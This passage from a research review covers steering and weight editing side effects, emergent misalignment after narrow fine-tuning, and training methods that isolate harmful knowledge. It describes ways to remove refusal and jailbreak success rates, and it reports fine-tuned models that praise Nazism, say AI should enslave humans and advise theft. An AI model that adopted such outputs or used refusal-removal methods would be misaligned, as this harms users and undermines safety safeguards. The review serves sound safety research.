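*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured side effects across a wider range of behaviors. The researchers applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Some interventions removed refusal, and others aimed to reduce bias or hallucination (false or unsupported statements). After each one, they tested the model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behavior, moral judgment and reasoning.

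If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, their two measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

entanglement = √[average of (y′ − y)²]

The first average covers the datasets for the target behavior, and the second covers all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. Entanglement here measures changes in behavior, not angles between directions as in Li and colleagues' measure. If four other scores change by 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.20, entanglement is about 0.10, nearly all of it from the last score. Because entanglement squares each change, it treats improvements and losses alike.

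Social behaviors, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, changed most, with scores falling by as much as 76 percent. Removing refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26 percent, severely in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2 percent, so testing reasoning alone would have missed these side effects.

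This seems to conflict with the large losses in mathematics that Zheng and colleagues and Eswar and colleagues found. The tests may explain some of the difference, because Siu and colleagues mostly tested reasoning with multiple-choice questions, while GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps, any of which can go wrong. Siu and colleagues also discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

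Siu and colleagues also report effectiveness divided by entanglement, which has the same weakness as the ratio in the invented example. One method for reducing bias had ratios above 7 in two models, similar to the ratios of the best methods for removing refusal. But no bias intervention achieved 20 percent of the possible improvement, while the best refusal interventions exceeded 50 percent in two of the three models.

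Conditional steering, a more promising variation, intervenes only when the model's activity on a prompt resembles a stored pattern. For refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of the filtered version. It worked poorly for bias because the test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the trigger, so it often intervened when it shouldn't have.

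### Automated audits

Even tests on 18 datasets can miss a side effect that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to search for such effects in the text that models write.

Their program gives the original and edited models the same groups of related prompts. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from a group and proposes a description of how the two models differ. A second language model then uses the description to judge which model wrote each of a new set of responses. The program keeps a description only if these judgments are more accurate than chance in a statistical test that corrects for the number of descriptions tried. To check the program, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt a hidden persona. They tested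 36 personas with four runs each, and in every run at least one surviving description identified the persona.

They then examined a Llama 3 model after a knowledge-editing method had rewritten ten facts. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. In longer responses, about 91 of 200 proposed descriptions survived. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although none of the edits was meant to affect its values.

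The results were much milder for a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Only about 11 of 200 descriptions survived, and nearly all of them concerned prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements about people and other subjects. On those prompts, the model more often left blanks or gave vague or incorrect answers.

A surviving description shows that two models differ, but it may combine several differences, and some of its details may be wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that their program examines typical responses, so it can miss failures that are rare or that only a determined attacker would find. At about nine cents per description, the program is cheap enough to run before choosing more precise tests. Engineers could also run it at several edit strengths and add the side effects it finds to a trade-off curve.

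### Does finer targeting help?

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whichever components normally produce the behavior. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead used the steering direction to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit. They gave each component a score g, the cosine similarity between its average output and the steering direction. The size of the edit to that component was

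λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

where ρ limits the overall amount of editing and α controls how many components the edit leaves alone. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, components with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 receive edits of 0, 1 and 3.5. With α = 0, they receive 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so even weakly related components change. Each edit alters a component's output only along the steering direction. In an attention head, it has most effect on inputs for which the head already wrote strongly along that direction.

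Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests disguised by two kinds of attack. They also measured how often it refused harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard:

| Edit | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
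| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

On harmful requests, Steer2Edit scores eight points higher than the strongest steering, and 28 points higher when the two methods have about the same rate of mistaken refusals. Comparing only the strongest settings would have missed most of the advantage in this case.

Even with this improvement, the model's average score on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5 to 28.0 percent. In the version with 70 billion weights, refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.6 to 97.0 percent, but the average score on other tasks fell from 51.8 to 35.7 percent. Ordinary steering could not reach that level of refusal in the larger model. Raising its strength from 1.5 to 2.0 lowered refusals from 79.4 to 57.7 percent, because the edit had begun to damage the target behavior too. The results were much better in a Qwen model that also accepts images,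 where refusals rose from 73.9 to 98.2 percent and the average score on other tasks fell by less than a point.

Editing fewer components seems to be part of the explanation. When Sun and colleagues spread out the edit by setting α to zero, the smaller Llama model almost entirely stopped refusing, and its average score on other tasks dropped to 6 percent. However, this also changed the total amount of editing. They also compared their method, Steer2Edit, with two others that select individual heads or neurons. With the better of these, the model refused 77.2 percent of harmful requests and scored 30.2 percent on other tasks, compared with 88.2 and 28.0 percent with Steer2Edit. The methods chose different components and changed them in different ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from precision.

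The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a few attention heads, but shortening a model's written reasoning required changes to many neurons throughout the network. Even for refusal, the weights identified depend on the method. Most of the rows that Eswar and colleagues ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B contained the incoming weights of neurons. Steer2Edit could not have selected these rows, because it edits only weights that write directly into the running vector. Eswar and colleagues' two main scoring methods also shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top-ranked rows, yet zeroing either set made the model refuse.

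Prompting is a simple alternative to precise edits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, express 500 concepts. It measured how well each method worked and its side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a short written prompt without also having larger side effects on average. Stronger steering usually increased both expression and side effects. Methods that learned their interventions from examples tended to have better trade-offs between the two than those that only averaged activity.

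Most of these concepts were unrelated to harm, and a hostile user may be able to talk a model out of instructions in its prompt, so weight edits may still resist attacks better than prompts do. Sun and colleagues did not compare Steer2Edit with prompting, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues did not test Steer2Edit. It would help to compare any such edit with a well-written prompt on the same trade-off curve.

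### Detoxification and dialect

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) provide some of the clearest evidence that reducing toxicity has uneven side effects. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, an early attempt to measure these effects, they applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. One trained the model further on non-toxic text, two altered its predictions as it wrote, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

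The researchers measured side effects with perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One method doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in what they call White-aligned English and quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

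The researchers then varied the strength of another method and compared harmless tweets in African-American English with equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high for the African-American English tweets as for the White-aligned ones without detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the greatest strength. Human raters also found that text generated with all four methods stayed on topic less well when the prompt was in African-American English. An average over all harmless text could easily have hidden this difference between dialects.

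Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the data used for detoxification. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistook it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments are about minorities. A simple calculation shows how this could affect steering too. Suppose that toxicity adds a vector t to the model's activity and dialect adds a vector d. If the texts labeled toxic and non-toxic otherwise have the same average activity, the difference between their averages is

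r = (q₁ − q₀)t + (p₁ − p₀)d

Here q₁ and q₀ are the shares of truly toxic text among the texts labeled toxic and the others, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of text in the dialect. If 30 percent of the texts labeled toxic are in the dialect but only 10 percent of the others are, r contains 0.2d. Subtracting r then pushes the model away from the dialect, even if t and d are at right angles. Choosing examples so that p₁ equals p₀ would remove this part of the problem.

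Later studies have found other uneven effects. Siu and colleagues found that steering could improve one measure of demographic bias while worsening another. Yang, Jiang and colleagues took interventions developed in English and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The interventions often still had the intended effect, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant to the request. Neither benchmark tests dialects, so it is unclear how far the 2021 result applies to current models and methods.

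### Three causes of side effects

Side effects arise in different ways, as pleiotropy does in genetics, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

In some cases, both behaviors use the component that the edit changes. Researchers can test for this by restoring only that component and checking whether both behaviors return. They also need to check that the other ability suffers even when the model doesn't refuse. The drop in mathematics scores that Eswar and colleagues found is probably mostly of this kind. Their edited models refused at most 8 percent of matched harmless prompts. If they refused mathematics problems no more often, refusals could explain no more than eight of the 22 to 34 points lost.

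More precise edits may help if the shared component can be divided or if another component can produce the desired change. Otherwise, engineers can restrict when the edit acts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered two models, with 70 and 27 billion weights, only at tokens where their activity fell on the wrong side of a boundary. This preserved general abilities better than steering every token equally. Restricting when the edit acts can't help if both behaviors depend on the same component at the same moment, and the trade-off may then be unavoidable without retraining.

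An edit can also affect one behavior through another, most often refusal. If a model refuses a share r of test questions and answers a share a of the rest correctly, its accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − r) × a

After an edit, a model's score on a benchmark can fall from 80 to 60 percent because it refuses a quarter of the questions or because it answers less accurately overall. Researchers can tell which happened by reading the responses. If the model is refusing, they can bypass the refusals to test whether it still answers those questions correctly.

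Sun and colleagues attribute some of the losses after ordinary fine-tuning to refusals of this kind. The same may be true of the harmless financial questions that Llama refused after Orgad and colleagues deleted its harm weights. If the ability is intact, protecting the weights for mathematics or finance would not help, and engineers should instead correct the refusals, for example by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

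Reported changes in a model's behavior can also be wrong because of errors in labeling or classification. Eswar and colleagues chose rows using the opening words of refusals, then scored the results with a classifier that is sensitive to similar wording. It might count a response as a refusal if the model opened with an apology and then complied. They point out that the edits also worked on a separate collection of harmful requests, but the same classifier could make the same mistake on those requests. People or a different kind of classifier should therefore check the full responses.

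In other cases, faulty labels produce an edit with real side effects, as they did in detoxification. Sun and colleagues tested for this by having a second language model relabel the 408 responses they had used to find a truthfulness direction. The two sets of labels agreed 84 percent of the time. With the original labels, the edit raised truthfulness from 40.3 to 53.1 percent but lowered the average score on other tasks from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. With the new labels, truthfulness reached 50.6 percent and the average score on other tasks was 66.3 percent.

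The labels clearly affected the result, but the second edit was also slightly less effective, so its side effects may be smaller partly because it was weaker. Comparing the full trade-off curves for both sets of labels would show whether the labels themselves made the difference. If the new labels gave a better curve, engineers could reduce side effects by improving the data, without changing which components they edit.

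Many side effects remain unexplained, including the political shifts that followed steering against hallucination. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause but stress that they have not tested it. Fitting many features into a model of this size forces only slight overlap between them, so there may be another cause. The accurate and inaccurate answers used to build the steering direction might have differed in political content, or the intervention might have weakened refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the steering did make the model answer some harmful requests. Researchers could rebuild the direction from politically balanced examples, then repeat the test while holding activity along the refusal direction at its original level. If the shift persisted after both changes, a component that handles both accuracy and political opinion would become a more likely explanation.

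## Fine-tuning experiments: narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful behavior can make it misbehave on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This suggests that these behaviors depend on something they share, but researchers disagree about what that is.

### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. It also answered ordinary questions by praising Nazi ideology, writing that AI should enslave humans and giving violent advice.

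To measure the spread, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 percent after the same kind of training. These rates depend heavily on the questions, though. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

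Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One learned from secure code and showed no similar misbehavior, so training on code was not the cause. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for security flaws, for instance to teach a class. It did not become broadly misaligned either, so the researchers suggested that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

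The third model learned to comply with harmful requests but didn't show the same broad misbehavior as the insecure-code model, which usually still refused such requests. Complying with harmful requests therefore seems to be a different behavior from emergent misalignment.

The finding about intent may not hold for every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

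### Bad advice

Edward Turner and colleagues produced stronger effects in 2025 with three datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Betley and colleagues cite misalignment rates of up to 40 percent for models trained on these datasets. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), models with as few as 14 billion weights could reach this rate while 99 percent of their answers stayed coherent.

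Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-1 LoRA adapter attached to a single weight matrix. The adapter adds uvᵀ to the matrix, so it changes the matrix's output only along one direction, u. This change can affect many subjects only if later layers already respond to u in ways that affect all of them. As with edits to facts, producing the misbehavior by changing one matrix doesn't show that the misbehavior is located there.

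Wang and colleagues extended the work to eight kinds of advice, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones.

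How far misalignment spreads also depends on what else is in the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was incorrect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) combined each of Turner and colleagues' datasets with an equal amount of ordinary chat. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18 percent.

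### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the shared component in the model's activity. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on one of GPT-4o's middle layers, then compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used to steer the model.

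The strongest of the ten features, named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also increased more in every misaligned model examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

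Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. A model that acts more like a malicious character is more likely to give bad medical advice, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the character, along with its other habits. This would be a case of vertical pleiotropy.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, but it doesn't prove that those stories created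 the features.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides the strongest evidence that the structure exists before the harmful training. The paper compared activity in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when the model was given the same response after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference had an average overlap of 0.51 across four unrelated subjects, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

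Removing these persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as high as 45.4 percent. Random directions had no such effect in either experiment. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result can't show that they are responsible only for the spread of misalignment beyond that advice.

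### Why training favors the broad change

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice and nothing else. In 2026, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared that narrow solution with the general one, in which the model also behaves badly in other areas. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, writing that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the training examples with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits them after a slight disturbance.

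A simple calculation shows how efficiency could cause the spread. Suppose that training can change a shared component by an amount s and a purely medical component by an amount n. The effect on medical answers is

y = as + bn

where a and b measure how strongly each component influences the answers. The effect on other subjects is just as. Gradient descent changes s and n in proportion to a and b, so the share of the medical effect that carries over to other subjects is

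as / (as + bn) = a² / (a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the share is 90 percent. To raise y by 10, training changes s by 3 and n by 1. Using only the medical component would require changing n by 10. The medical examples don't penalize effects on other subjects, so nothing pushes training toward the larger change.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the step-size schedule to look for narrower solutions. No schedule gave meaningfully better behavior on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This is expected from the calculation above, because the step size affects s and n equally. Getting a narrow solution would require changing the training objective or how strongly each component influences the answers.

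Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training, whatever the examples contain. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the answers with the most positive votes led to some broad misalignment, though the most unpopular answers led to more.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in models without safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a programming task. It then often gave misaligned answers, while a base model trained on secure code did not. Wang and colleagues got similar results with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

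### Deleting weights before training

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a small set of weights makes the spread possible. They used Turner and colleagues' three datasets and the same Llama and Qwen models as in their work on harmful requests. For each dataset, they

1. fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples;
2. had this copy answer another 1,000 prompts from the dataset;
3. used those answers to find weights that supported the bad advice but mattered less for harmless tasks, and deleted them from the original model;
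4. fine-tuned the edited model on the same 5,000 examples.

The researchers counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training data. The last condition excluded, for example, risky investment tips from a model trained on risky financial advice.

Deleting the weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while deleting random weights of similar sizes did not. In most cases, deleting weights chosen with one dataset worked about as well when the researchers trained the model on another. In one example, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him. After the same training, the version with the weights deleted suggested couples therapy.

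The edited models still learned the bad advice, so the deletion didn't work simply by blocking that learning. To test this, Orgad and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly each answer showed the behavior in the training data. They used the same 1,000 prompts that had guided the deletion, where a failure to learn should have been clearest. Models scored no more than 0.54 before fine-tuning. Afterwards they scored high, and the edited models scored almost the same as the unedited ones. A model can therefore learn the narrow behavior without the broad effects, even though ordinary training doesn't produce this result.

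In the calculation above, deleting these weights would correspond to reducing a, the influence of the shared component. If a fell from 3 to 0.5, training could still raise y by 10, but only 20 percent of the effect would carry over to other subjects.

Retraining can also remove most of the broad effect while leaving some of the narrow one. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Retraining it for 35 steps on correct health advice cut its misalignment score to 0.5 percent, but at the end of retraining it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

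The weights behind emergent misalignment differ at least partly from those behind answers to harmful requests. In the abstract of an earlier version of their work, Orgad and colleagues credited the reduction in emergent misalignment to deleting "harm generation weights in a narrow domain", which could suggest that both experiments deleted the same weights. They have since tested this by deleting the weights for answering harmful requests and then fine-tuning the models on bad advice. Emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. The number of weights deleted probably doesn't explain the difference, since for Llama the researchers used lists of weights of the same length in both experiments with two of the three datasets.

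This agrees with what Betley and colleagues found when they compared the insecure-code model with the one trained to comply with harmful requests. It also means "harm weights" is too broad a name for either set.

In the smaller Qwen model, deleting the bad-advice weights chosen with the extreme-sports data noticeably reduced programming ability.

Orgad and colleagues proposed that safety training packs harmful abilities into shared weights, so that training on one kind of harm affects the others. Results from models without safety training are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. A version of GPT-4o that never learned to refuse became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version did. The base Qwen model is weaker evidence, because related Qwen base models already had fairly separable harm weights.

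### Removing refusals in one area

Unlearning, which aims to remove specific behavior or knowledge from a model, can also change behavior outside its target. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families to stop refusing requests in one area, and the models also refused less often in some unrelated areas. The size of the effect depended on the area chosen. Areas that the models represented more similarly in their early layers were more likely to change together. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training largely restored the lost refusals.

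Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured refusals, not malicious answers to ordinary questions. A single direction can control refusal of many kinds of request, so weakening it for one kind could easily weaken it for others without changing the model's character. The finding is good evidence that refusals share a component, but it does little to explain why training on bad medical advice leads a model to recommend theft.

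### Weights, a direction or a character?

In the calculation about medical advice, s could stand for a set of weights, activity along a direction, or a character that the model imitates, and the spread would look the same in each case. These explanations can all be true at once, since weights produce activity, and activity along some direction may produce text in the style of a villain. To choose between them, researchers need predictions on which they differ.

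*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the same direction does not reduce the misalignment caused by every dataset, which suggests that no single direction is responsible in every case. In an OLMo model with 32 billion weights, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3 percent.

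Part of the difference may come from the format of the data. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code with the same content, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. A direction taken from a model trained on code may therefore partly represent writing code, which would make it a poor guide to what the two kinds of misalignment share.

A learned character should show a consistent set of traits, and some evidence fits this. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. But the misbehavior varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced recommendations to break the law but did not increase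 factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. Several characters, or several separate traits, would fit these results better than a single villainous character.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona for a different reason. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activity on each of 822 chat prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because they averaged the scores of prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the best result.

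When the researchers instead instructed models to act evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, although it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil character. That is reasonable, but the evil character could also emerge by degrees, more strongly on prompts that resemble the training examples. Betley and colleagues found that asking the insecure-code model to answer as Python code raised its rate of misaligned answers, which fits this possibility too.

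Results on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also make it hard to tell whether weights or directions better explain harmful behavior. Deleting the weights Orgad and colleagues identified left the narrow bad advice intact, but removing the persona directions during training eliminated it. The bad advice may depend on those directions, and the deleted weights may matter mainly for spreading it to other subjects.

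Researchers could test this by deleting the weights, fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice and measuring activity along the persona directions. High activity on medical questions but not on others would suggest the weights normally help the persona spread beyond medicine. If activity were low on both, the model would have learned to give bad advice without the persona. If activity were high on both but the model still behaved well on non-medical questions, activity along those directions would not be enough to cause broad misalignment.

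## Training designs that make harmful behavior easier to separate

Developers who edit a finished model have to work with whatever overlap its training produced between the weights behind harmful and harmless behavior, but they can also change the training. Some researchers have added toxic text to the training data so that models represent toxicity more distinctly. Others have confined what a model learns from certain text to a few chosen weights, or have left that text out.

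### Adding toxic text

Developers usually filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Li and colleagues suspected that this makes toxicity harder to remove later, because a model may store a rare property along much the same direction as common, unrelated ones. They first tested the idea on their tiny language model. Its training text came from three rules, each of which produced four distinct sequences from the same four symbols. Each sequence counted as a feature. They varied how much text one rule contributed and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When that rule's text was scarce, its features were more entangled than the others. As the amount grew, their entanglement fell sharply, nearly to the average for the rest.

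The researchers then trained versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added forum posts in steps of 5 percent, from 0 to 25 percent. They trained each version twice.

The researchers tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training a probe on the output of each attention head, using 8,960 statements that people had rated. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25 percent toxic text than in the one trained on clean text. The first model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters because the researchers steered only the 30 best heads. But probe accuracy doesn't measure how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others, so this result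 only indirectly supports the tiny model's result.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. ToxiGen contains statements about demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic completions. Toxicity scores range from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary web text less well.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% toxic | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% toxic |
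|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Medium and strong steering also raised its loss more, so part of its advantage comes from a stronger edit. For a fairer comparison, we can interpolate between the clean model's results. At a loss of 2.85, the clean model would score about 21 on ToxiGen and 15 on Real Toxicity Prompts, compared with 8 and 14 for the model trained on toxic text. The advantage at that loss is large on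 ToxiGen but negligible on Real Toxicity Prompts, though weak steering shows some advantage on both. The DPO results are more convincing because the model trained on toxic text was much less toxic on both tests at nearly the same loss.

Adding toxic text to the training data stopped helping at about 10 percent. Beyond that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10 percent on one test and 15 percent on the other. Toxicity may rise again because extra toxic text keeps making the untreated model more toxic after the benefit of a clearer representation has leveled off. Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

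Adding toxic text did little harm to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2 percent with no toxic text to 32.8 percent when toxic text made up 20 percent of the data, then fell to 31.4 percent when it made up 25 percent. The average on eight other tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text that an algorithm had optimized to elicit answers to harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5 percent of requests to the model trained with 10 percent toxic text. Chance could explain this gap. The evidence for adding toxic text is therefore much stronger for reducing toxic wording than for keeping the model from answering harmful requests.

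### Gradient routing

Adding text affects the arrangement of features only indirectly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to choose in advance where a model stores what it learns from particular text. In ordinary training, each example can change any weight, but gradient routing blocks or weakens some of those changes, depending on the example.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. They

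1. added new neurons to some of the layers;
2. trained the model on all the stories, but reduced or reversed learning in the original parts of those layers on selected words from the forest stories;
3. deleted the new neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

Gradient routing worked better than filtering when the researchers had labeled only some of the forest stories, although it made the model worse at predicting other stories. When a filter misses a forest story, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the new neurons may already predict much of an unlabeled forest story, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

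They saw something similar when they confined learning about the word "California" to one entry of the running vector. After training, that entry was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not confined learning about those words to it.

The method was less precise in a model with 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially damaged the model's performance in general, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to bioweapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. This suggests that the model had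 lost something specific to biology, but an attacker could easily retrain it on more than two texts.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. The rule for updating a weight then becomes

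new w = w − η × average of (m × ∂L/∂w)

where m is 0 if w is a shared weight and the example is labeled as biology, and 1 otherwise. Training treats each article according to its label:

- On articles labeled as biology, the whole model makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
- On articles labeled as other subjects, the reserved weights are temporarily zero. The shared weights learn to make these predictions alone.
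- On unlabeled articles, the whole model makes the predictions and any weight can change.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The earlier form of gradient routing blocked the learning signal as it passed back through the network, which distorted the updates to other weights and still let the unwanted text change some shared weights. Masking the update to each weight avoids both problems.

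At any given level of performance on general subjects, the masked model was worse at predicting biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The masked model also had a slightly higher loss on general subjects, equivalent to wasting about 5 percent of the training computation.

The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted subjects. It took 325 steps for a model trained without the biology articles, and 350 for both the masked model and one trained with the strict filter. The masked model's slightly weaker general performance may explain some of its resistance to retraining.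 When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its recovery eventually followed much the same course as that of the model trained without biology articles.

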